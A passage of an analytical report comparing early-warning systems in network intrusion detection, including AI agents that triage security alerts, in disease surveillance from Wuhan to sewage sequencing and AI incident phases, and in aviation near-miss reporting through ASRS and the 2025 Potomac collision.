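Errors are also more serious in security. A customer can ignore a poor book recommendation, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack may be disastrous. An anomaly detector also tends to flag a connection as unusual without indicating what it means, which is hard for the analyst to work out. Researchers had trouble even measuring these problems, because few organisations would share real network traffic, which contains private information.

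Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning in intrusion detection. They recommended giving a detector a narrow, well-understood target, and suggested that machine learning may suit variations of known attacks better than entirely new ones. If so, it would be more useful against threats such as the adaptive worm that the Toronto researchers built in 2026 than against a threat that nobody has described.

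### Newer detectors

More computing power has not removed the base-rate problem, because networks have also grown. *BARS* (2026) gives the example of a network with 10 million harmless connections a day, where a 1% false alarm rate produces about 100,000 false alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that security teams often face tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry estimates of 40–45%. These are percentages of alerts, so they cannot be compared directly with Axelsson's false alarm rate. The two figures may differ partly because people count different things as false. Many alerts are "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate.

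Some recent detectors treat a network as a graph, with computers as points and connections as lines between them, and use neural networks to find unusual connections. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, rebuilt five of these systems and tested them under the same conditions on four network datasets. A simple detector they built for comparison ranked first on two of the four and ran up to 575 times faster than the slowest system. On two of the datasets, no detector performed well enough to deploy.

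The published scores also depended heavily on choices that have little to do with detecting attacks. Changing only the length of the time window used to group connections shifted a system's average precision by a mean of 38.3%. Average precision is a standard measure of how well a system ranks attacks above harmless traffic. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) raises the related concern that a detector can score well by recognising what it has already seen if traces of the same attack appear in both the training and the test data.

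An attacker can exploit the complexity of these systems. Zhao and Hassan found eight combinations of detector and dataset in which the detector caught attacks. In three of these, adding two carefully chosen connections hid every detected attack. None of the 18 combinations they replayed could raise an alert as events arrived. A detector that has to wait for a batch of records may still help an investigation, but the delay reduces the lead time.

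### Language models that read alerts

Large language models have helped more with triage. An AI agent can read an alert, search the surrounding logs and decide whether a human analyst should see it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts came from real attacks, a far higher share than a security team would see. In a second set of 35 alerts, it recognised four of the five attacks.

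GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets combined, a good result from a small sample. Even if those alerts were a random sample of a team's workload, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a team with 10,000 alerts a day could get hundreds of false alarms. Later models may well do better, but showing this would take a much larger test with a realistic share of attacks.

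A harder test gave worse results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The agents had to choose which logs to search. They missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each of five common ways of organising their reasoning.

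The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, although they might have searched in the wrong place. When a search for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. One approach that did this corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

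Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It worked nearly as well with a small open-weight model, so how the work was organised seems to have mattered more than model size.

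Its reported scores imply that about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts reached analysts, a false alarm rate of a little over 1%. At the same rates, a team that received 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, would have to read roughly 125, of which about 8% would be real. Reading 125 alerts instead of 10,000 would be a large practical gain, even though most of them would still be false.

The test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, an analyst could have forwarded only the alerts from those two rules and caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Every case also began with an alert from an existing rule or detector. An agent that sorts alerts cannot act on an attack that raised none unless someone also sets it to search the raw records.

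### SolarWinds

In 2020 both methods failed against a very capable attacker. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to manage their networks. Customers trusted the updates and installed them. *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (Wales, 2021) reports that nearly 18,000 organisations received the code. The hackers then broke further into a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies. Their wider campaign had begun by September 2019, at least 14 months before anyone exposed it.

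The US government placed sensors, known as EINSTEIN, where federal networks met the internet. The first version, from 2003, recorded which addresses communicated with each other and when. EINSTEIN 2, from 2009, compared traffic with signatures, and a third version added automatic blocking in 2013. CISA, the agency that ran EINSTEIN, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that EINSTEIN's goal was to provide the government with "an early warning system" (CISA, 2021). CISA also explained that the government had not designed it to detect an unknown threat like the SolarWinds attack.

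GAO, Congress's auditor, had pointed out this weakness nearly five years before the attack came to light. In January 2016, its *Information Security* reported that EINSTEIN used only signatures, with about 2,300 active at any time across 228 sensors. The signatures at least partly covered only 29 of the 489 known flaws that GAO checked in common programs such as Java and Internet Explorer. Officials replied that they meant the system mainly for state-backed attackers, who often exploit flaws nobody has reported. Signatures are particularly poor at catching such attacks. GAO recommended adding a baseline of normal network behaviour.

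That would probably not have been enough. By 2020 CISA had a machine-learning tool for finding suspicious traffic, though it described the tool as limited. It told Wyden that commercial products that did not rely on signatures had also missed the intrusions. CISA was defending its own programme, but the victims included FireEye, a company that sells intrusion detection. The malicious code was hard to notice because it came inside a genuine update, waited up to two weeks before acting, and disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic.

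Still, some defenders saw signs of it. In late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed a server running a trial copy of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet, according to a Wired investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department asked Mandiant, then part of FireEye, whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft, but nobody grasped how large the breach was. Palo Alto Networks separately stopped the activity on its own network and sent signatures to its customers without realising it was part of a major campaign. Knake's *Most Tools Failed to Detect the SolarWinds Malware* criticises the company for not telling other security firms.

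FireEye uncovered the campaign through a much smaller sign, a late-November alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such alerts were common whenever popular new phones came out. This time staff investigated and found that the employee had not registered the phone, so someone else had access to the network.

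Over 100 employees then worked on the investigation for weeks. After running out of other leads, they took apart the SolarWinds software and found the hidden code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December. On 13 December, FireEye published ways to detect the code, and CISA ordered federal agencies to shut down affected versions of Orion. Within 72 hours, every agency that had reported using one had taken it offline. The warning came too late for the nine agencies but early for thousands of other organisations, which had the code but no intruder yet.

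MeriTalk reported that Wales told senators no intrusion detection system had caught the attack and that FireEye had not used one to find its own breach. That is true in a narrow sense, but an automatic alert about an unusual event started the investigation. The alert was weak evidence on its own and became strong when someone checked with the employee, which would be impossible to do for tens of thousands of alerts a day.

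EINSTEIN became useful once FireEye and others had published what to look for. CISA then searched the traffic records that the system's oldest version had been collecting and identified agencies that the hackers might have entered. The records let investigators look again for intrusions they had missed, although by then this could only limit the harm.

A simple firewall rule could have protected victims without anyone recognising the attack, because writing one only requires deciding which connections a server needs. CISA agreed that blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the code, and it knew of networks where this had worked. It added that such blocking would not stop every kind of intrusion and might be impractical for some agencies.

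CISA has since moved more of its monitoring inside federal networks. In December 2024 one of its senior officials said it could now detect state-sponsored hacking in real time, according to The Watch. The agency has no count of the intrusions it has missed.

### Decoys

Defenders can also avoid the base-rate problem by watching places where harmless activity is rare. Honeypots, such as Amazon's decoy servers, work this way. A decoy can also be a file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

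Axelsson's office shows why this works. The odds there were 1 to 50,000 because so many of the records were harmless. Suppose a decoy file in the office gets five visits in a year, three from intruders and two from a misconfigured backup program. An alarm on every visit would be right 60% of the time, without signatures or a model of normal behaviour. The owner could remove most of the false alarms by setting the backup program to skip the file.

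The astronomer Clifford Stoll used a decoy of this kind in the 1980s while managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts had led him to an intruder who was searching for military secrets. Stoll made up official-looking files about missile defence, and the intruder stayed connected reading them long enough for the authorities to trace the call to Germany. Knake compares FireEye's discovery to *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Stoll's book about the case.

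A decoy can reveal a new method of attack because the alarm depends on where the intruder goes rather than how they got there. For the same reason, it would work as well against an AI agent as against a human. But the alarm only goes off if the intruder touches the decoy. Mandia described the SolarWinds hackers as focused on particular people and information, and such disciplined attackers might never open a decoy file. A skilled attacker may also recognise a decoy and avoid it, or feed it misleading activity.

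Decoys on the open internet, by contrast, receive constant visits from automated programs scanning for weak machines. Nearly every visit is hostile, but most are routine attempts using old methods, so an analyst looking for a new attack still has to search for something rare.

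## Disease surveillance: early signals, unknown pathogens and missing denominators

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection of health information to find outbreaks and guide the response. A health agency looking for a new disease faces much the same problem as an analyst looking for a new kind of intrusion, because nearly every patient with a cough has a familiar illness. Agencies rely mostly on case reports from doctors, and on news stories and informal messages.

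### Reports from doctors

Most countries require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases, such as measles and cholera. Officials then compare the number of cases with what they would expect for the place and season. This produces consistent figures over many years, but doctors cannot use the list of reportable diseases to report one that does not have a name.

China created a reporting category for that situation after SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003. From 2004, hospitals had to report any "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (cause). *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* lists the criteria: no clear diagnosis, a fever, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a normal or low white-cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. Clinicians could enter cases directly into a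 national online system.

A new virus could fit this category, because the category was defined by symptoms rather than a specific germ. The next steps were less suited to finding one. Under the rules in force until 2013, laboratories tested samples for H5N1 bird flu and SARS, and did not have to look further if both tests were negative. Expert committees at three levels of government also had to consider a case before the national disease agency, China CDC, became involved.

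Doctors hardly used the system. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* describes a three-month check of admissions at two hospitals in 2016. Of 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections, 335 met the definition for reporting, but doctors had reported none of them. The most common reason, given by 76% of doctors, was that they had never heard of the system. But if every hospital had followed the rules, officials would have had to review about one in eight respiratory admissions.

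### News, rumours and local experts

Event-based surveillance means searching news, social media and messages from people on the spot for signs of an outbreak. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared three such systems. ProMED, which the International Society for Infectious Diseases launched in 1994, publishes reports from a worldwide network of experts. HealthMap, from Boston Children's Hospital, and PADI-web, a French system for animal diseases, use software to pick out news articles that mention particular diseases or symptoms.

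Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has combined software with human analysts since 1997. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS) platform brings together many such sources, including ProMED. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, noted in its *Second report on progress* (2021) that a growing majority of outbreak alerts reach WHO through news or social media.

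*Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues, 2020) counted 371 events that ProMED first reported as undiagnosed diseases between 2007 and 2018, about 31 a year. Only 34% later received a diagnosis.

Local health workers can often answer the urgent question about a reported outbreak, even when they can't identify the cause. In October 2020, media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths after bleeding symptoms, which raised fears of Ebola. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* describes how EpiCore, a network of volunteer health professionals, checked the report. Its local members confirmed the deaths and learned that three living patients with similar symptoms had tested negative for Ebola. This eased the alarm, but the cause of the deaths remained unknown because the families had buried the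 dead before anyone could test them.

### Wuhan, 24 to 31 December 2019

On 24 December, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatment, according to the Independent Panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021). On 27 December, a laboratory in Guangzhou identified a new coronavirus in a sample from Wuhan Central Hospital. The second date comes from *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which draws on a book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

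The same day, Zhang Jixian, head of the respiratory department at another Wuhan hospital, saw hazy patches on a married couple's lung scans. She insisted on scanning their son too, although he had no symptoms of pneumonia, and found the same patches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19's first weeks in Wuhan* (2021). Three infections in one family, including one in a person who seemed well, suggested that the disease might spread between people. On the 29th, her hospital reported seven cases to the city and provincial health commissions.

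On 30 December the city commission sent hospitals urgent notices that asked them to report their cases and keep the matter secret, but the notices leaked. That evening several doctors, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, privately warned friends and colleagues to take precautions. The advice was right, although the laboratory result they passed on wrongly identified the virus as SARS. Caixin Global's *How early signs of a SARS-like virus were spotted, spread and throttled* (2020) credits this mistake with first alarming the public. George Gao, the head of China CDC, learned of the outbreak from social media late that night, even though China had built a reporting system for this kind of pneumonia.

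WHO found out on the 31st in three ways. Taiwan's disease agency had seen media reports and emailed WHO to ask for more information. EIOS picked up a ProMED post with a machine translation of a Chinese news story about the leaked notice. WHO's office in China also spotted a public bulletin that the Wuhan commission issued that afternoon, announcing 27 cases.

### How early the machines were

Valentin and colleagues credit ProMED with a one-day lead over the official announcement, while HealthMap and PADI-web found the news on the day of the announcement. ProMED's lead was probably much shorter. Its *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is timestamped 23:59 on 30 December, but it quotes Chinese articles from the 31st and the official count of 27 cases. Time zones most likely explain the difference. Canada's Auditor General found in 2021 that GPHIN had issued no alert about the outbreak.

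*Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI*, a review from October 2025, reports that BlueDot, a company that monitors diseases with machine learning, sent notifications about a week before officials acknowledged a new coronavirus. Chinese officials acknowledged it on 9 January, which puts the notifications at about 2 January, after Wuhan's own bulletin.

A search for earlier signs of COVID-19 found little that anyone could have used as a warning. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* counted 11 reports of pneumonia from October to December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. One of the 11 described a serious unexplained pneumonia in November in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. That report stands out in hindsight, but a system designed to detect a rise in the number of reports would not have found one.

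The software therefore depended on journalists, who depended on a leak, which came about because doctors had noticed something odd. Yet of the 275 relevant articles that PADI-web collected up to 26 January, 45.5% came from searches for named animal diseases, because journalists had compared the new illness with bird flu or reported that doctors had ruled bird flu out. Searching for known threats can find an unknown one if people describe it by comparison. Valentin and colleagues also suggest searching for words such as "mystery" and "unknown".

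### Three weeks of delay

Taiwan acted at once. Its officials began boarding direct flights from Wuhan on 31 December and had checked 747 passengers and crew by 5 January, according to an official statement reposted in *China* (2019), a FluTrackers forum thread. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel's companion report, adds that Hong Kong had also announced screening by 1 January.

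In Wuhan, police announced on 1 January that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours. A less visible problem was that investigators had, on 30 December, limited the definition of a case to people exposed to the Huanan Seafood Market and their family members. From 4 January, the hospital set aside for the outbreak took only patients who had been exposed to the market. A person infected by a stranger on a bus therefore did not count, although such cases would have been the best evidence of wider spread. Two later studies linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market.

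On 3 January, doctors at Zhongnan Hospital identified an infected family of three, none of whom had been to the market. The hospital entered two cases in the national reporting system on 9 January. According to the Oxford University Press chronology, the system confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared from it. On 11 January, the city commission announced that investigators had found no new patients since 3 January.

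WHO alerted all governments on 5 January, but its own timeline (WHO, 2020) shows that it then sent mixed messages. On 14 January it told journalists that limited spread between people was "certainly possible", and on the same day it tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. Chinese experts confirmed on television on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and Wuhan locked down on the 23rd. The Independent Panel concluded that WHO could have told countries to assume that a new respiratory disease was spreading between people unless evidence showed otherwise. Such a rule would cause more false alarms, but it would still be worthwhile for an infection whose case numbers can double within days, provided that the first precautions impose little burden.

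WHO's emergency committee split evenly on 23 January 2020 over whether to declare an international emergency. Several members wanted more information, and they had no intermediate level of warning to choose. Amended rules that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, for pandemics, but no lower one. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments still did little until March, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Unlike the officials around the Indian Ocean in 2004, these governments had received the warning, but waiting seemed easier to them than acting.

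### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. Ginsberg and colleagues, who described the method in *Nature* in 2009, compared 50 million search terms with official figures on visits to doctors for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates were ready in about a day, while the official figures took a week or two.

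Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which came in spring, outside the usual season. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the official figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

They suggested two main reasons. Google had only 1,152 official data points to match against its 50 million terms, so some terms would fit by chance or because they were popular in winter. Google had also changed its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which probably led more people to look up flu even though the disease had not changed. Simply projecting from three-week-old official figures gave better estimates than Google's, and combining the two sources worked better than either alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates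 in 2015.

### Sequencing everything in sewage

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters in genetic material. A standard laboratory test looks for one chosen germ, but untargeted sequencing reads a random sample of all the fragments present and identifies them afterwards, so nobody has to list the pathogens in advance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Novel Coronavirus from Patients with Pneumonia in China, 2019* how scientists discovered the new virus this way in patient samples. Sequencing sewage would extend the search to people who never see a doctor.

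The virus is much harder to find in sewage. *What is the functional reach of wastewater surveillance* explains that people shed far fewer respiratory viruses than gut bacteria into it. Crits-Christoph et al. (2021), in *Genome Sequencing of Sewage Detects Regionally Prevalent SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, estimated that the samples they prepared for sequencing contained an average of about 4,400 copies of the COVID-19 virus. Before sequencing, they used a chemical method to pick out known respiratory viruses, which does not help detect an unfamiliar one.

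The expected number of fragments, or reads, from a virus is

expected reads = total reads × virus's share of reads

and the virus's share rises with the percentage of people infected. In *The Lancet Microbe* in 2025, Grimm and colleagues combined sequencing data with infection rates to estimate that relationship. For the COVID-19 virus, the share at a given infection rate differed by orders of magnitude between sets of samples. The table assumes a share of one read in ten million when 1% of people become infected in a week, which is towards the favourable end.

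| Newly infected in a week | Virus's share of reads | Expected from 300 million reads | Expected from 3 billion reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 3 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.3 | 3 |

If reads turn up at random, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − e^(−expected reads), which is 95% when the expected number is 3 but only 26% when it is 0.3. A single read is also weak evidence for a virus nobody has seen before. At a common read length, a pair of reads covers about 300 of the virus's 30,000 letters, so even 30 pairs would cover less than a third of it. A city of a million would already have 10,000 new infections that week.

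Sequencing ten times as much material gives the same evidence at a tenth of the infection rate. If infections double every three days, detection comes about ten days earlier, because a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings. If the virus's share of the sample were 100 times smaller, the extra sequencing would not be nearly enough to compensate.

Experiments also show the limits of untargeted sequencing. In *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, around 300 million read pairs per sample were enough to detect particular viruses, but covered too little of their genomes for reliable monitoring. Most of the material came from bacteria, and most of the viruses infected bacteria or plants. Selecting for chosen viruses before sequencing worked far better, but it required a list of what to look for, as signature detection does. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity*,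 from April 2025, found that samples that should have matched sometimes differed widely in how many viruses they contained. It used under a million reads in a typical sample, so some of that variation may be due to shallow sequencing. For now, untargeted sequencing of sewage can be used to search for an unknown pathogen, but it is expensive and detects pathogens late.

### Six phases for AI incidents

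The operator of a sewage plant knows roughly how many people it serves. Case reports usually lack such a denominator, the number a count is divided by to give a rate. When Wuhan locked down, officials had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths. The resulting 3% was not the risk of dying from an infection, because many mild infections were missing from the 830 and some of the patients still in hospital would later die.

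AI incident databases built from news reports have the same gap. In their April 2026 paper, Abraham and colleagues borrow the approach that health agencies took when COVID figures were too poor for precise estimates, which was to place an outbreak in a phase and match the response to it. They propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none has happened.
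2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and the controls work.

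A type of incident can also return to an earlier stage if a control stops working. The definitions mostly depend on rates, so the method first corrects incident counts for late reports, divides them by some measure of use, and adjusts for media attention.

Self-driving cars are a good test because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these official records with the AI Incident Database, which had collected 75 self-driving incidents from news reports since 2014. The two monthly series were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Automatic rules put a month in the same phase for both series only 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. (The paper counts 85 shared months, though the dates it gives span 74.)

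From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the news was roughly flat, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. The authors conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the incidents. That is plausible, but the fall was not statistically significant, since a trend that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were steady.

They then asked what knowledgeable people could infer from the news reports alone. From these, they identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the launch of its rival Cruise and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that risk depends mainly on distance driven. A warning system would have to test that assumption, since a bad software update is one of the things it should catch.

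### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the uses

No authority knows how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI) are produced. Abraham and colleagues had 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 but no denominator, so they substituted the "stars" that programmers gave eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, weighting older stars less. Stars measure programmers' interest and may not track the number of fakes, since one person with one program can make thousands. The researchers therefore describe their results as patterns of reporting relative to the availability of tools.

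After these adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, while the raw count did not surge until 2023. The analysis used data up to September 2025, so it does not show that anyone could have spotted the change at the time and gained a year of early warning. The paper links the rise to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub only in 2023, so they cannot have caused it.

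The rise persisted under changes to the model's main settings, but its label is less certain. The full six-phase rules classified the period since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, but the authors chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the underlying problem. Their judgement is reasonable, and it shows how much of the result comes from the experts rather than the data.

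### Where AI differs from disease

Public health is a good model for handling poor data in AI security. In both fields, reports arrive late and increase when people pay attention, and people have to make decisions before the figures are complete. The ability to respond matters as much as the diagnosis. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests, and Abraham and colleagues observe that "when a regulator called, someone answered". The same response isn't possible for a deepfake program that thousands of people have already copied, because nobody can recall it.

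Disease surveillance is a weaker model for forecasting AI incidents. Each infection can cause others, so this week's cases help to predict next week's. Most AI incidents do not cause further incidents, although an AI-powered worm would. Criminals also copy methods that work, but the number who do so does not double at a measurable rate.

Viruses mutate, sometimes with sudden effects, but a new variant does not normally reach millions of people in a single day. An AI company can release a new model to that many users at once, and the rate of incidents per use may change the same day. If it does, a rate measured on last year's model is a poor guide to the new one, much as Flu Trends' search terms were a poor guide to flu after Google changed its search engine.

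Developers know the date of a product release in advance, an advantage that epidemiologists lack with outbreaks. An agency could watch more closely in the weeks after a release and compare the rate of incidents with the rate before it. To calculate those rates, it would need usage figures from the developer, similar to the mileage figures that California collects from companies testing self-driving cars.

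## Aviation: confidential reports of near misses

Investigators can learn a lot from the wreckage of a crash, but a near miss may leave no evidence except the memories of the people involved. Since 1976 the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has asked pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers to report near misses in confidence.

### A near miss six weeks before a crash

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning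 pilots at other airlines. The crash prompted calls for confidential reporting, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, regretted that the earlier incident had not been open to "uninhibited reporting". According to an extract from its findings in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, TWA and the US Air Force had both told the regulator that pilots could misinterpret the phrase "cleared for the approach". The regulator had therefore been warned in general terms about the wording, but had no way to collect the cases that showed how dangerous it was.

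That regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened its own reporting programme in April 1975, according to its *Advisory Circular 00-46D*. But the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, and it recognised that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to take over. NASA had experts on human error in flying and no power to penalise anyone. ASRS began work on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

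### How a report becomes a warning

Anyone may report, and the FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021) invites accounts of "actual or potential discrepancies and deficiencies" that affect safety, which is broad enough to include hazards nobody has named yet. ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of them, flight attendants 15% and controllers 3%.

According to NASA slides (2021), two experts read every report within three to five days and look for anything urgent. Reports are confidential rather than anonymous. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and telephone number, so an analyst can call to ask what happened. NASA then returns the strip without keeping a copy and removes any other details that could identify the people involved. Analysts also combine reports of the same event from different people.

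If a report describes a fixable problem, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing chart, ASRS sends an alert to the organisation responsible. NASA's *Program Outputs* says ASRS "has no direct operational authority of its own", so it cannot order a repair. ASRS sent 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airports. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. Many of the other reports describe human errors that other crews can learn from, so they were not false alarms.

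Reading near-miss reports takes skilled people. Some years ago Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that its funding had not risen since 1997. Her staff reviewed every report at the time, but only 20% went through the full process of a call to the person who filed it, a summary and publication in the database.

Reporting also gives people limited protection from punishment. The FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence against the person who filed it. If the agency learns of a violation in another way, it will waive the penalty on conditions that NASA lists. The violation must have been inadvertent, the person must have had no violation in the previous five years, and the report must have reached NASA within ten days. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can qualify. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of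 either to the authorities with the names still on them.

Distraction in the cockpit is one hazard that ASRS helped reveal. In 1981 the FAA banned non-essential tasks and conversation during taxiing, take-off and landing, and during most other flight below 10,000 feet. NASA credits ASRS with "considerable" input into this "sterile cockpit" rule. Investigators had already blamed idle talk for a 1974 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, so the ASRS reports were not the only evidence. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

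### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River beside Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path that followed the river's east bank and passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane. The Black Hawk was flying above that limit, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

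The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compiles years of records of planes and helicopters coming close to each other near Reagan Washington National Airport.

| Source | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2 |
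| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | 26 |

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not emergencies, though the 85 closest are harder to dismiss. Helicopter pilots routinely told the controller that they could see a plane and would keep clear of it, a practice called visual separation. The radar data do not show which encounters involved this practice.

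After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no record of the requests or a reply. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the later collision. The FAA's charting office declined because its rules reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

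An automated FAA system that scans radar data also flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them and classified none as a near mid-air collision, so their review screened out a danger the system had detected. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that these reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule.

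Other organisations had only part of the evidence. The airline had its pilots' reports but not the radar data. The Army did not analyse its helicopters' flight data, although about half of the flights on the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Army pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area and may often have been unaware of close calls, because a helicopter crew gets no warning when only the plane has a collision-warning system. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in planes.

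Fear also kept some people from sharing information. Homendy describes an FAA safety specialist who would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The specialist told them that colleagues had not reported events even when reporting was mandatory, and that she had been harassed for objecting to unsafe practices. Controllers at the airport, however, said they felt comfortable filing reports.

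The danger was less obvious at the time than it looks in the table. For every 10,000 flights, planes near the airport received 13.9 automatic instructions to avoid another aircraft, compared with 21.7 nationwide. The airport ranked 114th of 257 on this measure, so an analyst comparing airports could reasonably have looked elsewhere first. But the system does not issue these instructions to a descending plane below 900 feet, where they would often be false alarms, so the data did not cover the part of the approach where the two aircraft collided.

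False alarms also affected the last defence, the control tower's conflict alert. It sounded less than half a minute before the collision, but it had also been audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the previous half hour. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. The controller still responded within seconds, asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, but the NTSB concluded that they had never positively identified it.

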